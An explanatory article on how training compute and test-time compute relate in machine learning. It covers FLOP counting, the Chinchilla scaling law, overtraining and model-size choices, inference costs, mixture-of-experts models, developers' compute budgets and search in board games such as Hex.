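# How Test-Time Compute Relates to Training Compute in Machine Learning

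## Training compute, test-time compute and how each is counted

Training compute is all the arithmetic used to produce a machine-learning system. Test-time compute, which many papers call inference compute, is the arithmetic the trained system performs each time it answers. Both are measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. The amounts vary so widely that researchers compare them in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten.

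A system that computes more for each answer could plausibly need either less or more computation to learn. A student who may work on paper needs to have memorised less than one who must answer at once, which suggests less. But the student also has to learn how to work through a long problem on paper, which suggests more.

### What a language model computes

Most of the recent evidence comes from language models. A language model is a neural network, which is a large calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters (or weights). It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The calculation runs in layers, each using the output of the one before. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces a probability for every possible next token.

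During pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, the model predicts each token in a huge body of text, and a number called the loss measures how bad the predictions are. A backward pass then calculates how a small change in each parameter would change the loss, and the training program adjusts the parameters to reduce it. Afterwards, developers often add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Training compute includes the computation used in all of these steps.

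To answer a question, the model generates one token, adds it to the text and runs again, so a longer answer takes more computation. A model can benefit from this by first generating a chain of thought, which is written working that it can read back as it continues. When OpenAI announced o1, a model of this type, in 2024, it published two charts, which Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* reproduces. They show that accuracy on a hard mathematics benchmark rose with both the compute used for reinforcement learning and the compute used to answer each problem.

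### The counting rules

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard rules for counting the compute used by a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes about 6ND FLOP, and generating each token takes about 2N FLOP.

The forward pass takes about 2N operations per token because nearly all its work is matrix multiplication, which uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations, 4N, because each layer needs two matrix products instead of one. One product gives the effect of the layer's weights on the loss. The other gives the effect of the layer's inputs, which the layer below needs for its own calculation. Training therefore takes about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for a text of D tokens.

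Checks support both steps. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, calculated the backward-to-forward ratio and measured it on small networks. The ratio can range from 1:1 to 3:1, but it is close to 2:1 for deep networks that process many examples at once. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) added up every operation for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and got totals between 0.99 and 1.10 times the 6ND estimate.

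The biggest omission from these rules for test-time compute is attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on earlier ones, because the compute it needs grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues put the extra operations per token at 2 × layers × context length × width, where width is the number of values that represent a token inside the network. Dividing this by 2N gives the context length divided by twelve times the width. They could ignore this term because they worked with contexts of 1,024 tokens. For a model of width 8,192, however, it equals 2N at a context of about 98,000 tokens, or about 49,000 using the operation list of Hoffmann and colleagues, which counts two such products per layer. Unless a model's design reduces the compute needed for attention, 2N is too low for very long chains of thought.

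A sparse mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, so N in both formulas has to be the number of parameters active for a token, which can be far below the total. How to count N is also ambiguous for dense models, though less so. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan's group left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers, while Hoffmann's group counted them. Embedding parameters are a small share of the total in large models.

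The 6ND formula also doesn't fit reinforcement learning, because the model has to generate an attempt before it can learn from it. Generating a token takes 2N FLOPs and training on it takes 6N, so each token the model learns from takes at least 8N. Each token in an attempt that the training program discards still takes 2N.

### The Chinchilla law and the square root

The rule C = 6ND fixes what a training run costs and leaves open how to spend the budget C. A developer can have a big model and little text, or a smaller model and more text. To find the best split, Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the loss with a simple formula:

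L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The term with N is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the term with D is the loss added by limited training. The other letters are fitted constants.

Minimising L with 6ND held fixed gives a·A/N^a = b·B/D^b. At the best split, then, a one per cent increase in parameters lowers the loss by as much as a one per cent increase in data. The best N therefore grows as C^(b/(a+b)). The exponents a and b are nearly equal, so the best N and D both grow roughly as the square root of C, at a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter.

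The team tested this with Chinchilla, the model that gave the law its name, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind's earlier Gopher used about the same compute to train 280 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, while Gopher scored 60.0%.

The published constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts both Chinchilla itself and the two other methods in the same paper. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a figure and traced the discrepancy to rounding and to a fitting procedure that had stopped too early. Their fit, L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366, gives an exponent of 0.513 for model size and about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the original rule of thumb. *Evaluating the Robustness of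 Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) compared three ways of counting parameters and found that the choice has fairly little effect on this rule.

Now put D = 20N into 6ND. Training costs C = 120N², so N is √(C/120), and the compute per token, 2N, is √(C/30). A hundredfold increase in training compute brings a tenfold increase in compute per token. For Chinchilla:

- Training: 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.
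- One generated token: 2 × 70 billion = 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP.

The square-root relationship depends on the Chinchilla result from Hoffmann and colleagues. Kaplan and colleagues had estimated that model size should grow as C^0.73, which would make compute per token grow much faster. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement partly to the earlier group using the same training schedule for every run, which made short runs perform worse than they could have.

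In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) compared language models published since 2012 and found that a single inference usually uses roughly the square root of the training compute, with a lot of scatter. For Chinchilla, for example, the square root is 7.7 × 10¹¹, more than five times its compute per token.

Among models built to this recipe, more training compute goes with more computation per token, because both quantities contain N and developers with more money build bigger models. Developers don't have to follow the recipe, and many no longer do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for the training loss at a fixed amount of training compute. A developer who expects heavy use has reason to train a smaller model for longer, a practice known as overtraining. Meta's Llama 3 70B reportedly had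 15 trillion training tokens, over ten times the Chinchilla amount according to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024). By the 6ND rule, its training took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but at inference it uses the same 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token as Chinchilla.

### Per token, per task and over a lifetime

"Test-time compute" can refer to three different amounts, and a claim that holds for one may fail for another. Compute per token depends on the size of the model. Compute per task also depends on how many tokens the model generates across all its attempts at the task. Lifetime compute is the total for every task and every user until the developer retires the model.

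Compute per task varies the most. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes capability as a curve over test-time compute, so an agent's score is only a lower bound if it is still rising when the evaluation stops. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports how many tokens agents needed across 289 software and cybersecurity tasks. Tasks that take a human expert a minute took the agents thousands of tokens, hour-long tasks took millions, and week-long tasks took billions. The table converts such token counts to compute for a model of Chinchilla's size, using the 2N rule and ignoring attention.

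| Use of a 70-billion-parameter model | Tokens | FLOP | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 1 | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 1 in 4.2 trillion |
| One-minute task | about 1,000 | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 1 in 4.2 billion |
| One-hour task | about 1 million | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 1 in 4.2 million |
| One-week task | about 1 billion | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 1 in 4,200 |
| Lifetime use equal to training | 4.2 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | all of it |

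As the last row illustrates, a dense model has used as much compute on answering as on pretraining once it has generated three times as many tokens as it trained on, because 6ND divided by 2N is 3D. Villalobos and Atkinson note that models in wide use often go far beyond that point.

### Serial and parallel computation

Two computations with the same number of FLOP can have very different serial depths. Serial depth is the number of steps that must happen one after another because each needs the result of the last. Thousands of processors can do the multiplications within a neural network layer in parallel, but the layers must run in order. Chinchilla's forward pass is 80 layers deep, which limits what the model can compute before it produces a token.

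A chain of thought adds depth because each new token starts another pass that can use the previous one's output. In Chinchilla, a single chain of 10,000 tokens runs through 800,000 layers in sequence. A hundred separate chains of 100 tokens use the same number of FLOPs by the 2N rule, but each runs through only 8,000 layers. Which arrangement is better depends on the problem. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that some problems, including mathematical reasoning and simulating physical systems, need dependent steps that no amount of parallel hardware can efficiently replace. A FLOP count alone does not show whether a system divides its compute between sequential and parallel steps in a way that suits the task.

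### Trading one kind of compute for the other

Systems that perform equally well form a curve on a chart of training compute against test-time compute, with both axes in orders of magnitude. The slope of this curve is the exchange rate, or how many orders of magnitude of one kind of compute replace one order of magnitude of the other.

The Chinchilla law is enough to draw one such curve. Villalobos and Atkinson did this by writing N as half the compute per token and D as the training compute divided by three times the compute per token. With the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, a model half Chinchilla's size, with 35 billion parameters, needs 2.6 times the data to reach the same loss. Each training token takes half as much compute, so total training compute rises by only 30%. A model with 17.5 billion parameters needs 21 times Chinchilla's data and 5.2 times its training compute to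 match its loss.

The first halving of model size requires about 0.4 orders of magnitude (OOM) more training compute for each OOM saved per token, and the second requires about 2. The exchange rate therefore worsens as the model shrinks. Below roughly 11 billion parameters, the loss from limited model size alone exceeds the whole allowance, and by this formula no amount of training text would make up for it. The estimate for the second halving is already doubtful because it assumes about 1,700 tokens per parameter, while *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) notes that Hoffmann's group ran its experiments at ratios below about 100.

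That tradeoff is measured in compute per token. Others are measured in compute per task and have different exchange rates. For AlphaCode, a system that writes programs, Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that generating more candidate programs for each problem could save one order of magnitude of training compute but would require 1.5 orders of magnitude more test-time compute. These rates are hard to interpret without knowing the technique, the task and the starting point.

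### Substitution and dependence

In each of these exchanges, one kind of compute substitutes for the other at equal performance. If substitution were the only relation between the two, the answer to the opening question would simply be that more compute per answer allows for less training.

Test-time compute also depends on training compute, because a system has to learn to use more test-time compute well, and that learning takes training compute. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a mild form of this dependence. A model's size and the length of its training determine how much compute each attempt at a problem takes and how good the attempt is, so one cannot sensibly plan training without knowing how the model will answer. Epoch AI describes a stronger form in an essay on the cost of inference. It agrees that when a model can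 solve a task by computing longer, doing so is often cheaper than more reinforcement learning. But it adds that reinforcement learning can enable a model to do tasks it could not do before with any amount of test-time compute. On those tasks, test-time compute can be traded for training compute only after the model has learned the skill.

Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, distinguishes models that improve with more compute only up to the most they used per task in training from models that keep improving past it. He calls the ability to go past it compute extrapolation. This ability affects how much compute training requires. If a model of Chinchilla's size had to practise on tasks of a million tokens each, generating the text alone for a million attempts would take 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, about a quarter of the compute used in its pretraining. A model that could learn from short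 tasks and apply the skill to long ones would avoid most of that computation.

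## Model size and the division of a developer's compute

The simplest way to trade training compute for test-time compute is to overtrain a small model until it predicts as well as a bigger one, which doesn't require the model to learn a new way of working. Training then takes more compute, but generating each token takes less. Whether this saves compute overall depends on how many tokens people will want from the model. Choosing a model's size is therefore part of deciding how to divide a developer's compute between training models and running them.

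### The curve of equal loss

In terms of compute per token, k, and training compute, C, the Chinchilla law becomes

L = E + A/(k/2)^a + B/(C/3k)^b

A smaller k makes the first fraction bigger. To keep the loss the same, the other fraction has to shrink by the same amount, and that takes more training.

With the refitted constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, Chinchilla's limited size adds 0.0815 to its loss and its limited data adds 0.0752. Halving the parameters to 35 billion multiplies the size term by 2^0.348, which raises it to 0.1037. To keep the loss the same, the data term has to fall to 0.0530, a reduction by a factor of 1.42. The data term is inversely proportional to D^0.366, where D is the number of training tokens, so D has to grow by a factor of 1.42^(1/0.366), which is the 2.6-fold increase given earlier. The smaller model therefore needs 3.6 trillion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion.

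The extra 30% of training compute comes to 1.78 × 10²³ FLOP. The smaller model saves 7 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per generated token, so it offsets the extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* cites Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI was generating about 100 billion tokens a day. At that rate, 2.5 trillion tokens take 25 days. Halving the model again, to 17.5 billion parameters, reduces total compute only after another 66 trillion tokens, which take nearly two years at the same rate.

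Breaking even isn't the same as being the best choice, because some size in between may beat both. If people will use G tokens over the model's lifetime, the developer wants the point on the curve with the smallest total, 6ND + 2NG. Setting the derivative to zero gives

G/3D = (a·A/N^a)/(b·B/D^b) − 1

The left side is serving compute divided by training compute. With no demand, this ratio is zero and the equation reduces to the Chinchilla rule for minimizing training compute. The equation has no neat solution for N, but one can easily pick a model size and calculate the demand it suits.

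| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training FLOP | Lifetime demand that makes this the best size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ | about 0.1 trillion tokens |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | about 100 | 7.7 × 10²³ | about 9 trillion tokens |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | about 1,700 | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | about 360 trillion tokens |

All three models have the same predicted loss. At a demand of 9 trillion tokens, the 35-billion-parameter model uses a quarter less total compute than Chinchilla would.

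Developers cannot reverse this exchange and save training compute by making a model larger than the Chinchilla law recommends, because such a model takes more compute both to train to the same loss and to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* puts early flagship models such as GPT-3 and Gopher at only one or two training tokens per parameter. They were therefore too large for their training compute, and their developers used more compute than necessary both to train them and to generate each answer.

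### Planning for demand

In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues fixed the loss and searched numerically for the model size and amount of training text that use the least compute over the model's lifetime, counting both input and output tokens. For a demand of 2 trillion tokens, a 7-billion-parameter model with extra training can replace a 13-billion-parameter one and save 17% of the total compute. To match a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model at a demand of 10 trillion tokens, the best choice had 13.6 billion parameters, used 2.84 times as much training text, and saved 28%. When demand is far below the amount of training text, the Chinchilla choice is close to the best.

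But they used the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues first published, which distort the comparison. The 17% saving in their example implies that the 13-billion-parameter model they were replacing had more than 40 training tokens per parameter, so it was already overtrained by the usual rule. Repeating the 30-billion-parameter case with the refitted constants and a baseline of 20 tokens per parameter gives a best size of about 12 billion, with four times the text and a saving of about 40%. Training a smaller model on more text is still better with the refitted constants, but the size of the saving changes.

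All of these calculations may also extrapolate the Chinchilla law beyond the data used to fit it. To check, Sardana's group trained 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters on between 10 and 10,000 tokens per parameter. Loss kept falling as the ratio rose, and models with lower loss had higher average scores on a large set of knowledge, reading and reasoning tasks. Only the smallest model reached 10,000 tokens per parameter, and the others stopped at 1,000 or fewer.

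The loss also fell more slowly than the law predicts. When the group fitted the formula to runs of up to 100 tokens per parameter and then added the longer runs, the curve became flatter. A law built from ordinary training runs thus overestimates how much extra text helps, so the 17.5-billion-parameter model in the table would probably need more than 29 trillion tokens.

Part of the problem may be that the formula treats model size and data as separate contributions to the loss. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a law in which the two interact. On a collection of training runs called Farseer, this law had less than half the error of the Chinchilla form when predicting runs with more data than those used for fitting.

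De Vries (2023) suggested that a model smaller than about 30% of the Chinchilla size cannot catch up, no matter how much text it is trained on. Sardana's group saw no sign of such a limit, because loss never levelled off in their runs. This is weak evidence, since a small model's loss can keep falling forever without reaching that of a larger model. For example, the refitted formula implies that a model below about 15% of Chinchilla's size can never match Chinchilla's loss, yet it predicts that the loss of a model with 150 million parameters will fall by about 0.1 between 1,000 and 10,000 tokens per parameter.

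### When FLOP are a poor measure of cost

A FLOP often costs more in use than in training, although the comparisons so far have counted the two equally. To generate a token, the chips have to fetch the model's weights from memory, and when they serve only a few users they spend most of their time waiting for the weights to arrive. Sardana's group assumed that chips reach 50% of their peak speed in training but only 1% when generating text. A 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that handles 2 trillion tokens uses only 1.3% more FLOP than the most compute-efficient size for that demand, but on the group's assumption it costs 36% more than the cheapest size.

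A provider with many users can do much better than 1% by batching, or fetching the weights once and using them for many people's tokens at once. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.6 running on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. Reading the weights takes about 0.9 milliseconds per step, whether the rack serves a hundred users or several hundred. If each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, memory is the bottleneck up to about 870 simultaneous users, and arithmetic is the bottleneck beyond that. With 25,000 tokens of input, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at about 130 users, because attention needs much more of it.

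These figures are idealised. When Epoch AI compared its theory with 111 real runs, it had to assume the chips reach about 65% of their stated arithmetic speed and 30% of their stated memory speed.

### Parameters that don't work on every token

Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so a larger model can need less compute per token than a smaller one. Kimi K2.6 has 1 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for any one token, which takes 6.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP before attention. That is less than half of Chinchilla's figure, though Kimi K2.6 has fourteen times as many parameters.

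Because only active parameters count toward compute, a developer can add sub-networks, called experts, to increase the model's capacity without increasing compute per token in training or use. The square-root relationship between training and inference compute doesn't hold for such models, since it relied on a single N that set both capacity and compute per token. The equal-loss formula can't simply be applied to a sparse model either, because its constants come from dense networks, and there is no reason to expect that either the active parameter count (32 billion) or the total (1 trillion) would be the right N.

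Sparse models save arithmetic but not memory. All 1 trillion of Kimi K2.6's weights have to be available, which takes 500 gigabytes even at half a byte per weight. With few users, the chips can skip the experts that no current token uses. Above roughly 100 users, almost every expert is in use, and the chips read the whole model at each step. Sparse models therefore suit companies that can spread this reading over many users. Someone who runs Kimi K2.6 alone needs the same 500 gigabytes for a single stream of text.

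Pruning removes the parameters that matter least in a trained network. In the version that Villalobos and Atkinson studied, the developer trains a network, sets the smallest 20% of the weights to zero, resets the rest to their starting values and trains again. After about ten rounds, a tenth of the weights remain. Each round takes less compute than the last because the network has shrunk, so the total is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on, or about 4.5 times the original training compute. Pruning therefore adds roughly 0.7 OOM of training compute and reduces the compute per use by 1 OOM.

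This is a better rate than overtraining gives for a reduction of that size, but the evidence comes from vision networks rather than language models. Small networks also tolerated less pruning than large ones. The arithmetic also counts zeroed weights as using no compute, both in the later rounds of training and in use, which is true only if the chips can skip them.

### How to divide the whole budget

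Because a developer can trade training compute for test-time compute in several ways, it can ask what share of its total compute should go into training. Ege Erdil considers this question in Epoch AI's essay on allocating compute. He starts from the apparent coincidence that a year of serving and one training run used similar amounts of compute, although one could easily have used a thousand times as much as the other. Generating a hundred billion tokens a day comes to about 36 trillion a year. Models of the time trained on about 10 trillion tokens, each needing three times the compute of a generated token, so a training run took as much compute as generating about 30 trillion tokens.

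His explanation is that a lopsided split wastes compute. Suppose 10 times as much training compute always makes up for a tenfold cut in test-time compute. A company that uses 1 zettaFLOP (10²¹ FLOP) for training and 100 for serving could then use 10 for each, and its users would notice no difference. Its total would fall from 101 zettaFLOP to 20.

For other exchange rates, let p OOM of training compute replace q OOM of test-time compute, and let the company use X compute for training and Y for serving. A small step along the curve of equal performance adds training compute in proportion to pX and removes serving compute in proportion to qY. These changes are equal at the split that minimizes total compute, so pX = qY, and training's share of the total is q/(p + q).

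In Erdil's example, 1 OOM of training compute replaces 2 OOM of serving compute, and the budget is 300 zettaFLOP. An even split gives 150 to each. Raising training by 0.1 OOM brings it to 189, and lowering serving by 0.2 OOM brings it to 95, so the same performance takes about 283 zettaFLOP in total. The formula gives a split of 200 for training and 100 for serving. From that split, the same step raises the total to 315, and a step in the opposite direction raises it to 317.

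The condition for the best model size is a special case of this rule. At 35 billion parameters, a further small cut in size requires 0.86 orders of magnitude (OOM) more training compute for each OOM of serving compute it saves. This size is best when demand is about 9 trillion tokens, and at that demand serving also takes 0.86 times as much compute as training.

Erdil relied on Villalobos and Atkinson's survey of techniques to argue that real exchange rates are close enough to 1. The table shows the largest exchange they found for each technique, in orders of magnitude. The last column gives the result of applying Erdil's formula to the average rate.

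| Technique | Training compute | Test-time compute | Best share for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, more text | 1.2 | 0.7 | 37% |
| Pruning | about 1 | about 1 | 50% |
| Tree search in a board game | 1.6 | 1.6 | 50% |
| Many attempts, cheap to check | 3 | 6 | 67% |
| Many attempts, costly to check | 1 | 1.45 | 59% |

They gave no figures for chain of thought. They also expected techniques that work in similar ways to interfere with each other, so a combination would save at most 2 or 3 orders of magnitude.

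The shares all fall between about a third and two thirds, but this is weaker support for rough parity than it appears, because Villalobos and Atkinson measured each exchange only over the range where its rate was better than six to one. Their table couldn't have included a rate bad enough to justify a very lopsided split.

The first row also requires an enormous amount of text. With the refitted constants, cutting Chinchilla to a fifth of its size (0.7 OOM) takes 1.3 OOM more training compute, close to Villalobos and Atkinson's 1.2. The resulting 14-billion-parameter model needs 137 trillion training tokens, about nine times what Llama 3 had. Villalobos and Atkinson also gave an example in which 2 OOM more training compute saves one OOM of compute per token, but by the refitted formula no amount of text would be enough to achieve that.

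### Where the parity argument breaks

Erdil thought that if he was wrong, the most likely reason was that developers run out of ways to trade extra training compute for lower serving compute. If a developer has already shrunk its model as far as possible and has no other way to reduce the compute used per answer, serving compute grows with demand and can become many times the training compute. This is consistent with the formula, in which the best share of compute for training falls towards zero as the exchange rate gets worse.

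The developer also has to choose a model size before it knows the demand. Among the models in the table of equal loss, a company that expects demand of 360 trillion tokens would build the 17.5-billion-parameter model. If demand is only 9 trillion, it uses 2.4 times the compute it needed. A company that expects 9 trillion would build the 35-billion-parameter model, and if demand is 360 trillion, it uses about 1.7 times the compute it needed. Overestimating demand is the worse mistake here, because the company can't recover the compute it spent on training, whereas a company that underestimates demand can train a smaller model later.

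Memory limits matter because they change what a FLOP costs. If a FLOP has one fixed price in training and another in serving, the same derivation works with money in place of FLOP, and spending should follow the formula. However, the price of a FLOP in serving varies with how many people use the system at once and how long their texts are. Chips also get cheaper, so compute for serving next year costs less than compute for training today.

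Erdil also held performance and demand constant. A company may instead spend any saving on a better model, which attracts more users. In that case, parity describes the cheapest way to offer a given service but is a poor guide to how much a growing company will spend on training and on inference.

### What developers actually spend

Companies rarely publish how they divide their compute, and the categories in the available figures don't match the theory. The figures usually separate serving from research and development (R&D). R&D includes the final training run for a released model, but also experiments, synthetic data generation and models that nobody outside the company uses.

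Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) concludes from reported figures that OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between R&D and serving in 2025, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024. For Anthropic, Epoch AI uses press reports from December 2025 that projected training costs of $4.1 billion, revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40% for the year. If all the cost of sales is computing, serving would have taken the remaining 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion.

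Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, broke down the R&D compute spending of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed that spending when they listed their shares. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the models' FLOP, chip efficiency and rental prices.

| Developer and period | R&D compute | Final runs as a share of R&D (estimated) | Serving |
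|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion (estimated) | 9.6% | less than half of compute (from reported figures) |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half of compute (from reported figures) | no figure | about half of compute (from reported figures) |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion (press report) | no figure | $2.7 billion (inferred) |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million (disclosed) | 22.6% | no figure |
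| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million (disclosed) | 12.3% | no figure |

The MiniMax share depends heavily on one video model, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. The shares for OpenAI and Anthropic are also not directly comparable. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Anthropic pays for the compute when cloud companies such as Amazon sell access to its models, while OpenAI did not before 2026. Including the compute that cloud companies used to serve OpenAI's models would increase OpenAI's share for serving.

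If all R&D counts as training, training took about 50% of compute at OpenAI and 60% at Anthropic, which fits Erdil's prediction well. The figures don't fit if only the final runs count. If OpenAI's final runs were still about a tenth of R&D in 2025, it used roughly ten times as much compute to serve its models as to produce the ones it released. By Erdil's rule, that would make sense only if cutting serving compute by another OOM required about 10 OOM more training compute. On the refitted Chinchilla curve, a dense model of Chinchilla's quality reaches that tradeoff at roughly 10,000 training tokens per parameter. Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter.

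There is a case for counting all R&D compute as training compute, since experiments also improve models and reduce the compute needed to run them. But researchers have measured exchange rates only for training runs. Nobody has measured how many orders of magnitude of experiment compute replace one order of magnitude of serving compute, so OpenAI's even split is consistent with the theory but doesn't test it. Budgets, competition and the supply of chips could also produce an even split.

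Demand may now be pushing developers towards answers that are cheaper to produce. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year. The number of tokens that Google and other providers process was growing about tenfold a year. Epoch AI derived the capacity figure by modelling chip performance and combining it with sales, and its curve up to 2032 is a projection. The token counts are a rough proxy for demand, because they mix large and small models and prices changed over the period. If the gap is real, Epoch AI expects large models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones. That would increase the reward for overtraining, though each further cut in model size takes more extra training compute for the same saving in inference compute.

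Newer estimates show why FLOP alone are a poor guide to this capacity. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that capacity for agents, which work through long tasks with little supervision, had grown 4.6-fold in one year, while the chips' raw 8-bit arithmetic had grown only 2.6-fold. The higher figure comes from an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Both figures are calculated from chip sales rather than counts of tokens served. They also don't show how any AI company divides its own compute, because Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers probably use less than half of the world's total.

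The late-2026 figures for the leading companies are mostly totals. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI has committed roughly $50 billion for the whole year. Epoch AI doesn't divide either figure between training and serving.

Dividing these totals is becoming harder. Models generate large amounts of text during reinforcement learning, which is part of training, and researchers increasingly use finished models in their work. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, had recently been doubling about every month. Those agents answer requests just as they would for a customer, but a company could reasonably count the compute as R&D.

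## Search in board games and poker

With search, a program can use more compute on each decision to match a program that had more training. This is the reverse of overtraining, which uses more training compute to reduce the compute needed for each answer. Game programs used search this way long before language models wrote chains of thought, and the tradeoff is easy to measure in games because wins and losses show playing strength.

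### Monte Carlo tree search

In principle, a program could find the best move in Go by following every continuation to the end of the game and working backwards. There are far too many continuations for that, so programs explore some of them and estimate who is winning where they stop. Noam Brown, who built several poker programs, lists the sources of such estimates in the slides for his thesis talk, *Equilibrium Finding for Large Adversarial Imperfect-Information Games*. Early chess programs used formulas that people wrote, AlphaGo learned from expert games, and AlphaZero learned from games against itself.

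AlphaZero, which DeepMind built for chess, shogi and Go, combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. The search builds a tree of positions, called nodes, by repeating three steps:

1. Start at the current position and follow the most promising moves to a position that is not yet in the tree.
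2. Add that position as a new node and run the network on it.
3. Use the network's estimate to update the average value of every move on the path to the node.

When the compute budget runs out, the program plays the move it has tried most often. The most promising move at each point is the one with the highest score:

average value + c × P × √n / (1 + m)

P is the network's probability for the move, m is the number of times the search has tried that move, n is the number of times it has tried any move from that position, and c is a constant that sets how much P counts.

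Suppose values run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, c is 1, and the network assigns probabilities of 80% and 20% to two moves. After nine tries of the favourite with an average value of 0.5, its score is 0.74. The untried move scores 0.6, counting its unknown value as 0, so the search stays with the favourite. After 16 tries with the same average, the favourite scores 0.69 and the other move 0.8, so the search tries the other move.

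Each node takes one forward pass, so test-time compute per move is the number of nodes times the compute for a forward pass. Most of this computation is serial, because each path depends on the averages from earlier paths.

### The exchange rate in Hex

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measures how search trades off against training in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a rhombic board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero agents on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. He varied training compute by changing the length of the run and the size of the network, which ranged from one layer of one neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, and saved 2,800 snapshots along the way. Every search during training used 64 nodes.

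The agents then played each other to get Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Jones set perfect play at zero Elo by matching the best agents against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. With the search still at 64 nodes, ten times the training compute added about 500 Elo in the middle of the range. Each step up in board size required about seven times as much compute for perfect play.

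To measure how training compute trades off against test-time compute, Jones took snapshots of agents trained on the 9×9 board and varied only the test-time search, from 1 to 512 nodes. Each tenfold increase in training compute replaced about a fifteenfold increase in test-time compute, until the search was down to a single node. This was a side result, measured on one board size.

Replacing training compute with search saves far more compute in training than it adds per move. Jones found that a network needing about 500,000 FLOP per forward pass could learn to play perfectly on the 9×9 board. If such an agent trains with 10¹⁵ FLOP instead of 10¹⁶ and compensates by searching 150 nodes per move instead of 10, it saves 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP in training and uses 7 × 10⁷ more per move. It therefore needs less total compute until it has played about 130 million moves.

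Jones hadn't expected so little test-time compute to replace so much training. He attributed this to the fact that a search only has to find a good move in one position, whereas training has to improve play across all the positions that might come up.

### Why the rate changes with strength

Villalobos and Atkinson repeated the experiment with Jones's code and data, so their replication isn't fully independent. They fitted the results with

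Elo = E + f(log C) + g(log M)

where E is a constant, C is training compute, M is the number of search nodes, and f and g are S-curves. An S-curve is nearly flat at first, then steep, then flat again. A barely trained network plays almost at random, and a little more training hardly helps. Near perfect play there is hardly anything left to gain. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which supplied the formula for these curves, also fitted it to Jones's results for one agent and accurately predicted the effect of search sizes outside the fitted data.

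Elo stays constant when a gain on one curve cancels a loss on the other, so the exchange rate is the slope of the training curve divided by the slope of the search curve. It changes wherever either curve bends. Among weak agents, 1 OOM of training replaced slightly more than 1.6 OOM of search. Among strong agents, 1.6 OOM of training replaced 1.1 OOM of search, or about 0.7 OOM of search per OOM of training. Jones's rate of 1.2 lies between these two.

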